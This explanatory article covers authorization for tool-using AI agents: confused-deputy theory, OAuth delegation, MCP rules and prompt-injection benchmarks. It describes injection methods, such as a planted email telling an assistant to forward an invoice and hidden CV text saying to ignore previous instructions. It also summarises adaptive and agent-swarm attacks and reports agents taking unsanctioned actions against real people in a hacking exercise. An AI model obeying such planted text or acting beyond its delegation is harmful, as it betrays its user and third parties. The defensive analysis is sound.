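# Authorization for AI agents and its limits against manipulated inputs

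## What does it mean to authorize an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, it calls a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Some tools only look up information, but others send mail, move money or delete files, so an agent needs authority much as a bank clerk does. Authorization is the decision whether a given party may perform a given action. Computer scientists developed most of the vocabulary for it decades ago, for shared computers on which only some users were supposed to read sensitive files such as the payroll.

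Agents fit that vocabulary imperfectly. They read text that strangers can write, and what they read affects what they do.

### The agent loop

For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize her unread mail. The developer has given the assistant a `read_inbox` tool, and also a `send_email` tool because the user wants it to write replies on other days.

The model cannot open the mailbox. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation that the maker of the Claude models gives to developers, "The model never runs anything on its own." It emits a structured request, and other software carries the request out. One pass goes like this:

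1. The application sends the model the user's message, along with a description of each tool and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that here names `read_inbox` and asks for unread messages only.
3. The application runs the operation with the mailbox credentials it holds, and gets back the text of, say, twelve emails.
4. The application sends the model a new request, which contains the user's original message, the model's tool call and the text of the twelve emails.
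5. The model either emits another tool call, which takes the application back to step 3, or writes the summary and stops.

(For a few tools, web search among them, Anthropic's own servers run the loop. Several searches can finish before the developer's application sees any of them, which matters to anyone who planned to inspect each call in their own code.)

The trouble starts at step 4. In Anthropic's *Tutorial*, which builds a calendar assistant, the code puts the tool's output into a message with the role "user", the same role that carries the person's request. The output is labeled as a tool result, with an identifier that ties it to the call, but the label is only more input to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the situation with databases. A programmer can pass a value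 to a database engine so that the engine will never interpret it as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token (roughly, the next fragment of a word) from all the text so far. David C grants that marking off the data can make an attack harder, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this vulnerability the way programmers fixed the database one.

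So the user's request and a stranger's email arrive in one context, and the model works out what to do from both.

### Who is asking, and who decides

An authorization check belongs between steps 2 and 3, after the model has proposed an action but before anything has happened. Describing the check requires a few terms.

A principal is a person, organization or program whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the source of much of this vocabulary, calls it "the unit of accountability". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, arranges the principals around an agent in five layers: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the services its tools reach. The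 person who sent the seventh of those twelve emails has no authority in any of these layers. Their words still reach the model because, as the review observes, an inbox is both something the agent has permission to read and a possible source of hostile instructions.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. The mail server can verify that a request comes from this assistant, acting for this user, without determining whether this message may go to this address, which is the authorization question. People easily confuse the two when agents are involved. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AgentCap* that an agent's credentials often stay valid for a whole session, so one successful login is treated as permission for everything that follows. They describe the underlying mistake as merging the choice of an action with the decision to allow it.

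A policy is the set of rules that determine which tool calls an agent may make. The enforcement point is the software outside the model that applies those rules and blocks the calls that fail. Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as building an impenetrable wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. For an agent, the guard stands between the model's proposed call and the tool. Surapani and colleagues argue that the guard should treat whatever the model outputs as a request, never as evidence that someone has already approved it.

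Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight design principles, two of which come up often in work on agents. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error, which assumes that programs will go wrong. The assistant only needs to read an inbox to summarize it. If the developer withholds `send_email` for that task, the assistant cannot send any email, whatever the twelve emails contain. But the same user wants it to write replies tomorrow, and if it always has the privileges for all her tasks, it will have more than it needs for most of them.

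The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A check at login is not enough, and Saltzer and Schroeder were wary even of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They also said the principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is hard with an agent because the immediate source of a `send_email` call is always the model, which may have emitted the call because of the user's message or because of the seventh email.

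Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, the guard refuses any request that no rule covers. A mistake in a rule that grants permission then tends to show up quickly because a legitimate action fails, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions can go unnoticed for years. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" presents all eight of its principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and cautions that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms can create false confidence in the whole system.

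### The confused deputy

Checking every access can still produce the wrong result. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic demonstration. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and write them to STAT, a file in SYSX. For this they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The company's billing file, BILL, was also in SYSX.

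Then a user who had learned the name BILL ran the compiler and supplied that name for the debugging output. The compiler requested write access to BILL from the operating system. The operating system checked the compiler's license, which allowed the write, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler did have the right to write in SYSX, and nobody had skipped a check. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but people had good reasons to want them there. It could refuse to write them in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might legitimately want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but then somebody would have to amend the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.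 The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody else gave the compiler license to write in SYSX.

He explains that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It was supposed to use the license to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

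In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call the kind of authority the compiler had "ambient authority", meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if it deems the person in front of it worthy. Ordinary Unix file permissions work like this. A program names a file, and the request succeeds or fails without the program choosing a credential to present.

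The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable token or reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. (The term here has nothing to do with how skilled a model is.) In a capability system, the administrators would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and a user who wants debugging output would give it one for a file that the user can write to. The user has no capability for BILL to give, and typing the name would not work because the compiler no longer opens files by name. In the original system, the name came from the user and the right came from the license, and the operating system combined them without anyone having intended it. A capability prevents that particular accident by keeping the name and the right in one object.

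The same fix works on modern Unix. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a launcher program with little authority of its own that opens the debug file and passes the compiler a file descriptor. The descriptor is a number that stands for that one open file, and a process can't gain access to a new file by guessing such numbers.

Miller and colleagues note that capabilities make it possible to write a deputy that cannot be confused, but do not guarantee that every deputy is written that way. A program that holds several capabilities and tries each in turn until one works can be confused just as the compiler was. To avoid this, the deputy has to keep track of what each capability is for.

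### Why an agent is a harder case

In the compiler, the programmer fixes the purpose of each capability in the code. One line writes statistics using the capability for STAT, and another writes debugging output using the capability from the user. A comment in the user's source code reading "please put this in the statistics file" would not change which capability either line uses.

An agent has no such lines. The model works out what `send_email` is for each time, from all the text in its context. Suppose the seventh email tells any AI assistant that reads it to forward the user's latest invoice to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the assistant emits a `send_email` call. The user gave the assistant the right to send mail from this account, and the call uses no forged token and names no forbidden file.

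One formal definition shows how far this has moved from the older problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes $R$ for the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, and says that an agent acts as a confused deputy when

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

In other words, the agent is allowed to access the resource, but the person instructing it is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and runs the query. The fix is for the agent to act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. This doesn't help in the inbox example, because the user is allowed to send mail from her own account, so both pairs belong to $R$ and the condition never holds. The author of the seventh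 email is the one who lacks authority, and the formula does not include that person.

Narrowing the capability from mail in general to mail to one named colleague would put the attacker's address out of reach, but it requires checking the values of the call's arguments as well as which tool the agent uses. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe an agent with authority to make payments that reads a tampered transaction record. The resulting payment can have a legitimate-looking stated purpose but go to the attacker. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) makes the same point about format checks, which can reject a malformed account number but cannot detect that a well-formed one belongs to a thief. The paper assumes that the attacker controls content but not code, which requires only the ability to send an email, and it therefore treats the model as an untrusted parser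 of text.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler, but he thinks nobody can fully repair a language model, and that developers can only make attacks less likely and limit what they achieve. That prediction may be too pessimistic, since the technology keeps changing, but his design advice seems sound even so. He advises developers to consider what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and to treat that as the worst case. He also passes on a rule, which emerged from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant loses the right to send mail as the user once it opens a stranger's message. That would stop the forwarded invoice, but it would also prevent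 the assistant from answering the user's mail.

### Planted instructions and false statements

The sentence in the seventh email is an instruction planted by an attacker. In this attack, usually called indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent carries them out. An attacker can also lie to the agent without giving it any instructions.

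David C illustrates injection with a job applicant who uses hidden text in a CV to tell the screening model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This works only if the model treats the text as an instruction rather than as data. Another applicant might openly claim ten years in a job she never held. That lie can deceive a model that assesses the CV exactly as the recruiter asked, and it can deceive human recruiters too.

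Suppose a user asks her assistant to send a signed contract to her accountant, but an attacker posing as the accountant's firm has emailed her that the firm has changed its address. The email contains no instructions. The assistant looks up the accountant's address, finds the most recent one, and sends the contract there. Because the user asked for the contract to be sent, a rule that forbids sending would block her task along with the attack. A rule that allows only addresses already in her contacts would stop the theft, but it would also block the delivery if the accountant really had changed addresses.

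Many real messages combine a claim and a request, such as "We have moved, please send the contract to the new address", and no filter will reliably separate them. The distinction is still useful because it separates an agent that has taken up someone else's task from one that is carrying out its own task on bad information. A policy written for the task can often catch the first, because the tool call doesn't fit what the user asked for, but it may miss the second, because the call can look correct.

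Mellafe Zuvic notes that a check on tool calls does not constrain the text an agent returns to its user. If the user had asked only for the summary, the assistant could include the accountant's new address in it without calling `send_email`, and she might then send the contract there herself.

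## Why are authorization schemes for agents being built?

If models reliably ignored instructions like the one in the seventh email, a developer could leave `send_email` enabled and worry much less about who had written to the user. Models have become much better at this since 2024, but the amount of improvement depends on the attacker, and the standard tests used a weak attacker.

### How AgentDojo and ASB work

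Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built what became the most popular benchmark for injection attacks on agents. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack team chat, a travel agency, and a bank. Each contains invented data and the tools to read and change it, 74 tools in all. The researchers wrote 97 tasks that a user might set, such as paying the bill in a particular file, and 27 goals that an attacker might have, such as sending as much money as possible to his own account. They then paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. For the office, Slack, travel and bank environments in that order, this gives

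$$(40 \times 6) + (21 \times 5) + (20 \times 7) + (16 \times 9) = 629$$

test cases.

In each case, the attacker's text is in a place where a stranger could plausibly have put it and where the agent will look, such as the body of an email. The agent works on the user's task, and ordinary code then compares the environment before and after to check, for example, whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

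They report three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without malicious side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker gets what he wanted. An agent that never does anything has a perfect attack success rate of zero, so that number means little without the other two. (The benchmark has grown since. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, put it at over 900 combinations.)

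*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more ways to attack the agent. Besides planting text in tool results, the attacker can tamper with the user's prompt, the agent's stored memory, or the developer's standing instructions to the model. The benchmark has 10 scenarios, 50 ordinary tasks, 20 normal tools and 400 attack tools. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool, which the researchers have already added to the agent's toolkit. AgentDojo instead counts changes to the environment, so percentages from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

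Across 13 models, the attacks in ASB succeeded an average of 27.55% of the time through tool results and 72.68% through the user's prompt. An attack that combined several routes succeeded 84.30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested three defenses against attacks through tool results, such as putting delimiters around the user's request. The best one lowered the average success rate from about 28% to 25%.

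They add a score that combines usefulness and resistance:

$$\text{NRP} = \text{PNA} \times (1 - \text{ASR}).$$

Here PNA is the share of tasks that the agent completes when it is not attacked, ASR is the attack success rate, and NRP stands for "net resilient performance". Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR of the 13 models, 19%, but it completed none of the tasks, so its NRP is zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest NRP, about 44%, because it completed all of the tasks, although 56% of the attacks on it succeeded.

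Those models are two years old and their percentages are out of date, but one of the 2024 results is still useful. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple way to limit tool exposure, meaning which tools the agent can call at all. Before reading any text an outsider might have written, the model picked the tools it needed for the user's task and lost access to the rest. The attack success rate against GPT-4o fell to 7.5%, lower than with any defense that tried to make the model less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. Many of the user tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required writing or sending something.

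The same experiment showed the limits of this approach. In 17% of the test cases, the tools the user's task requires are enough to carry out the attack. An agent also can't always choose its tools in advance, because the result of one call may determine what it has to do next. And if a user gives the agent several tasks in one session, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait for a task that comes with the tools the attack needs.

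### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo came with a handful of ready-made attack texts and warned against relying on them, because it is very easy to build a defense that stops a particular attack but fails against an attacker who knows about the defense. The benchmark was meant as a framework to which other researchers would add new attacks, but many ran the ready-made ones anyway.

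A fixed set measures the share of a few known texts that work. This is the wrong measure because an attacker needs only one text that works, and when one fails he can change it and try again. When Debenedetti and colleagues let their attacker use the best of just four phrasings for each case, the success rate rose by about another 10%.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses with methods that revise the attack text according to how the target responds. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the majority of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two defenses that reword or mark up the prompt let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. Against a model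 trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios, and the humans collectively succeeded in every scenario in that subset.

All 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested depend on a model to behave well or to recognize an attack. Some change the prompt, some retrain the model, some put a second model in front as a filter, and some use a hidden test to detect whether the input has changed the model's behavior. None uses an enforcement point to check tool calls against a policy. The experiments therefore give a strong reason to want something other than these defenses, but they don't establish that authorization works better.

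Their attackers also had a lot of computing power and, in some tests, could see how suspicious the filter rated their inputs. Someone who sends one email to one stranger has neither advantage, though he may be able to practice first on his own account with the same product.

### A swarm of attacking agents

By late 2026, the fixed attacks and many of the adaptive ones from 2025 had mostly stopped working on new models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether model developers had therefore solved the problem. The Google DeepMind team built 100 synthetic scenarios, each of which gives the agent tools from two unrelated domains. The user's task needs only one domain, and the attacker wants a particular tool call from the other. In their example, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent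 enter blood pressure readings in a health tracker.

Most of these goals are deliberately harmless, because Kurakin and colleagues wanted to measure whether the model follows instructions in a tool result at all. A model might refuse to leak a password because it recognizes the harm, even if the instruction has deceived it. An attack counts only if the agent calls exactly the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

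The attacker is a group of 16 agents, in eight teams of two, which share notes on what has worked. Each agent can test at most 20 attack texts on the target, so the group has 320 queries per scenario. The researchers report the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed, for the first 150 queries and for all 320. The results below are for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, as the attacker.

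| Model under attack | Resisted for 150 queries | Resisted for the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and build an agent on. They do well on ordinary tests of ability and almost always lost here. Argon was by far the most robust of the seven, and it still gave way in 34 of the 100 scenarios. (With only 100 scenarios, that figure is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.)

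Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses that Google normally runs outside its models, so these numbers describe the models rather than the products. In a smaller test, they left those defenses on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using GLM-5.3 as the attacker with a limit of only 25 queries. The attack succeeded in 6 of the 80. That is a much better result for the defender, but the attacker, the query limit and the type of goal also changed, so it's hard to know how much the outside defenses contributed.

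In this dataset, the attacker's tool always belongs to a domain that the user's task doesn't touch. A developer who exposed only the tools in each task's domain, such as tutoring tools for a tutoring task, would therefore have blocked every attack, even with the weakest model. This is partly an artifact of how the researchers paired the goals, since real attackers can target tools that the task needs, as in that 17% of AgentDojo's cases. But when an attack requires a tool that the agent doesn't have, the agent can't make the call, however persuasive the text is.

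### Might better models make outside limits unnecessary?

Limits on an agent's permissions block legitimate work, and somebody has to write them. It would be convenient if training made them unnecessary, and the figures support this hope more than one might expect.

Argon resisted every attack within 150 queries when the attacker was one of the three weaker Gemini models. Kurakin and colleagues report that human attacks reused from the Gray Swan arena, a public competition in injecting instructions into agents, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because they were better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. That trend has reversed within the Gemini family, where resistance to the strongest attacker at the full budget rose from 1% for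 3.6 Flash to 66% for Argon.

Real attackers also seem to be some way behind the researchers. Google searched the public web for prompt injections and published the results on its security blog in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages but contains little social media. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers searched for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. They mostly found individual website authors playing pranks or running experiments. Some pages tried to make a visitor's AI assistant delete all the files on the machine, but Google considered these injections too simple to be likely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the passages of Google's post in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks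 Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The study is better evidence about typical attackers than about the worst ones, because a search for known patterns tends to miss the most inventive attacks and a web archive doesn't include people's email.

Training is hard to rely on because attackers also get better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of attacks within 150 queries when the attacker was a copy of itself. When the attacker was Argon, the same defender resisted only 34%. An agent that was reasonably safe at release can therefore become unsafe when someone else releases a stronger model.

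Tests in which the same model attacks and defends give one indication of whether attackers or defenders are gaining. At 150 queries, resistance was 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for Argon. Resistance rose sharply from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash, but there is no clear trend after that, since the later differences could easily be noise with 100 scenarios. Four models from one company are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results don't suggest that defenders have a growing advantage over attackers.

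The headline figures may also overstate the defender's resistance, because in most of the experiments the attacking agents started from a fixed collection of strategies and couldn't carry lessons from one scenario to the next. When Kurakin and colleagues let Argon start with no strategies but keep what it learned, the resistance of 3.8 Flash at 150 queries fell to 5%, compared with 35% when Argon started with none and kept nothing. Real attackers certainly learn from one victim to the next. It is unknown how well Argon itself would resist attackers that learn this way.

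So better models are worth having, and they leave less for the guard to catch. Someone who uses the most robust model and faces only casual attackers might rarely need the guard. A company that has built its agent on one of the open-weight models would need it more often, as would a bank whose attackers have a good reason to make 320 queries. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenses should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone.

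### The powers that agents hold

How much harm a remaining failure can do depends on what the agent can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) has the best count so far of tools for agents, and Surapani and colleagues cite that count in their review. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a program can offer tools to an agent. Most of the large agent developers support MCP.

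Stein sorted the tools by their effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Stein estimated use from download counts, which were available for 3,854 of the servers that offer these tools, and he can't observe whether anyone called a tool after downloading it. The counts also exclude tools that companies build privately. Still, a shift this large is hard to attribute to flaws in the download data alone.

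Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Software development accounts for 67% of the published tools and 90% of the downloads. But Stein sees fast growth in potentially high-stakes actions in financial transactions.

The kind of tool is changing too, which may matter more for authorization than the number of tools. Stein attributes the rise in action tools to general-purpose ones, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. If a tool only sends cryptocurrency, a policy can name it and limit the amount. But a tool that clicks the mouse can send cryptocurrency, delete a mailbox or order lunch. Permission to click covers all of these, and a guard that receives only the coordinates of a click can't distinguish them. General-purpose tools also let an agent browse the open web, where it is more likely to encounter instructions planted by strangers.

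Deployed agents have already caused harm. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also cites agents that deleted production databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which he classes as mistakes rather than attacks. In his account, a model's tendencies determine whether it will try something harmful, but whether the attempt does damage depends on its tools.

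### Agents that overstep on their own

Perfect resistance to injection would not have saved those databases. An agent can also go beyond what its principal wanted by misunderstanding the task or by pursuing it in a way nobody had considered.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times on several models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, although no outsider had manipulated them. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had misconfigured some of the tasks. It still concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

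This is perhaps the most durable argument for putting the limit outside the model. A filter that looks for injections can't catch an unauthorized call that no injection caused. An enforcement point checks only whether the call is within what the principal allowed, regardless of whether the agent proposed it because of a stranger's email, a misunderstanding or excessive zeal. But the limit has to be narrow enough. If the only rule is "internet allowed", an agent can download the software it needs, but it can also write to strangers.

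### What security and standards bodies want

In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes ranked lists of software risks, released a new Top 10 for applications built on language models. Kurakin and colleagues cite it when they state that prompt injection is among the top security risks for agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed agent identity and authorization in an early, non-binding concept paper.

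Surapani and colleagues set three more specific conditions for a trustworthy deployment. Someone should be able to trace every consequential action to a human principal, the action should stay within what that person delegated, and the person should be able to contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions from end to end. They also propose to treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which a system acts on text from an untrusted source with the user's authority. On that view, the system has failed if it allows this, even if no model could have recognized the text as an attack.

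## How does authority pass from a person to an agent, and from one agent to another?

A service needs a record of the delegation to trace an agent's action to a person and check that it stays within what she delegated. A user who gives an agent her password creates no such record. The service receives an ordinary login, and the agent can do anything she can do, including changing the password.

OAuth, a delegation protocol maintained by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), solves this problem for ordinary software. The IETF's charter for OAuth gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose users order prints from another company. OAuth lets the printing company fetch a user's private pictures without learning her password or taking control of her account. An agent can take the printing company's place with few changes to the protocol, but what the agent will do with its access is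 much harder to predict.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

Suppose the user wants her assistant to read documents she keeps with an online storage service. The assistant's application, called the client in OAuth, needs an access token from an authorization server. That server often belongs to the same company as the storage service.

1. The application opens the user's browser at the authorization server. It identifies itself and names the scope it wants, such as `files:read`.
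2. The user logs in there and approves the request. The application never sees her password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the application with a short-lived code.
4. The application trades the code for an access token. It also presents a secret whose hash it sent in step 1, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The application attaches the token to every request it sends to the storage service.

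The storage service checks that an authorization server it trusts issued the token, that the token hasn't expired, that it is meant for this service, and that its scope covers the requested operation. If the token passes these checks, the service returns the document.

A scope is a named set of permissions that each service defines for itself. `files:read` usually covers every file the user can read, and a scope for sending mail usually covers any message to anyone. The scope does not record the task for which the user approved it.

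The model never needs to see the token, because the application makes the calls. A planted instruction therefore can't get the model to reveal it. But the instruction can still get the model to propose a call, which the application will make with a valid token.

*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes many access tokens as a little like cash, because anyone who steals one can use it. An extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a cryptographic key, and the client must prove with each request that it holds that key. This stops a thief who has copied the token, but it doesn't protect against a deceived agent, because the agent's application holds the right key.

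### Three extensions, and one narrow request

Three other extensions let a client ask for something more specific than `files:read`. The IETF has published all three as numbered documents called RFCs.

Resource indicators (RFC 8707) let the client specify, in a `resource` parameter, the service where it will use the token. The authorization server records that service as the token's audience, and any other service should then refuse the token. Without an audience, a malicious service that receives the user's token could present it to another service that trusts the same authorization server.

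Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) let the client describe the permission as structured data, in a parameter called `authorization_details`. Here is a request to read one contract and do nothing else, before the application encodes it for the browser:

```
response_type  = code
client_id      = (address of a file describing the assistant)
redirect_uri   = (address to which the browser returns)
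code_challenge = (hash of the application's secret)
resource       = (address of the storage service)
authorization_details = [
  {
    "type": "document",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "contract-114"
  }
]
```

If the user approves, the token permits one action on one document. The assistant can't use it to read her tax return or to edit the contract.

This precision has drawbacks. The storage service must define what a `document` permission means and enforce it, which takes more work than checking for a scope. The assistant also has to know which document it needs before it requests permission. If the user said "find the contract with the March deadline", the assistant would first need permission to search, which is much broader.

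Commercial products have started to use the extension. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a product that uses rich authorization requests to let a shopping agent browse a catalog and place orders, but not access account settings or payment methods. The article is an announcement from Descope, which sells login software, so it is evidence that the feature exists, but not that many shops use it.

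Token exchange (RFC 8693) addresses the question of who is acting for whom. A client presents a token it already holds and asks the authorization server for a different one, perhaps for another service or with a smaller scope. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for her. If the main assistant has passed the work to a second agent, which looks for deadlines, the contents might look like this:

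```
{
  "sub": "the user",
  "aud": "storage service",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "deadline agent",
    "act": { "sub": "main assistant" }
  }
}
```

The `act` (actor) entry identifies the agent making the current request, and the entry nested inside it identifies the previous agent. The storage service can then log that an agent read the contract on the user's behalf, whereas with a shared password it could log only the user.

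Companies can also use token exchange to avoid sending the user to a browser for every service. *Cross App Access (XAA) Flow*, documentation from Stytch, another login vendor, describes the process. The user signs in once with her employer's identity provider, the service that manages staff logins. If the employer's policies allow it, the agent's application exchanges proof of that login for a signed statement addressed to another service. That service verifies the signature, audience, application and user, then issues its own access token. This makes background work possible, but the employer's administrator makes the decision that the user would otherwise make on the consent page.

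### Credentials for the agent itself

In a basic OAuth grant, the client is a piece of software. Thousands of people may use the same assistant, and one person may run several copies of it for different purposes, all under one client identity. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed to give each agent its own credentials. Their framework has three tokens:

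- The user's ID token identifies the person. It is the same token that websites already use for logins through OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that handles authentication.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities, limitations and relationships to other systems.
- The delegation token authorizes that agent to act for that user. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, the limits of the delegation and an expiry time.

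A service that receives all three can verify that it is dealing with an agent, whose agent it is, and what the person delegated.

To show why it helps to describe an agent's limitations, South and colleagues give the example of a physician who uses an agent in a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with the physician's ordinary credentials, so the portal treats the agent as able to use the whole patient record. But the agent can't process video, and the record includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the portal had been given a description of the limitation, it could have requested human review of the video.

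The user still has to say what the agent may do. South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce on its own, since "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. Formal permission languages are precise, but they can get long and most people can't write them. South and colleagues therefore suggest having a language model translate the user's plain language into formal rules. In their example, the user writes that the agent may read and write in the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders. The model lists the project's resources and writes a rule that explicitly denies access to "financials2023". The user then reviews the rule, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

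After that, ordinary software applies the rule, and an injected sentence can't change what it means. The translation is the weaker part. A reviewer can see that "financials2023" is on the forbidden list, but she may not notice that a folder called "misc" also contains invoices. If the policy allowed everything it didn't forbid, the agent could open next year's "financials2024". The fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended would prevent this by denying access unless it is explicitly allowed. South and colleagues don't test how reliably models translate such rules, leaving that to later work.

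They also prefer rules about resources to rules about tasks, because a computer can easily determine whether a file is in a certain directory, but not whether an action is part of "drafting a financial report". Resource rules make a more reliable safety net, but a less precise one. For example, an agent with permission to write in projectAlpha can still overwrite the wrong file there.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

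The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard through which programs offer tools to agents, also builds on OAuth. Its current rules are in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, July 28, 2026). *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives March 30, 2027 as the planned date for the next version.

Under these rules, the program that offers the tools, called an MCP server, plays the role of the storage service. If an agent's application contacts it without a token, the server rejects the request and indicates where to find the authorization server. It should also list the scopes the request needs. The application then goes through the OAuth steps and must include the `resource` parameter.

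The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to verify that each token was meant for it and never to forward that token to another service. A calendar tool that relies on another company's calendar needs a separate token from that company. Otherwise every tool the agent uses could collect tokens that work elsewhere. According to the same document, binding a token to one service works only if the authorization server supports it, and clients must send the parameter that requests this binding whether or not it does.

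The July revision also tightened several checks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client must now validate the authorization server's name when a response includes it. This protects against a hostile server that tries to trick the client into handing over a code issued by an honest server.

MCP leaves much of authorization to the implementer, including whether to use it at all. Tools that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the machine's settings instead of following these rules. Each developer chooses what scopes exist and how much each covers. If a server doesn't indicate which scopes to request, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, so least privilege depends on the developer keeping that list short. The specification doesn't define rules for individual tools or for the values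 of their arguments, which the next section covers.

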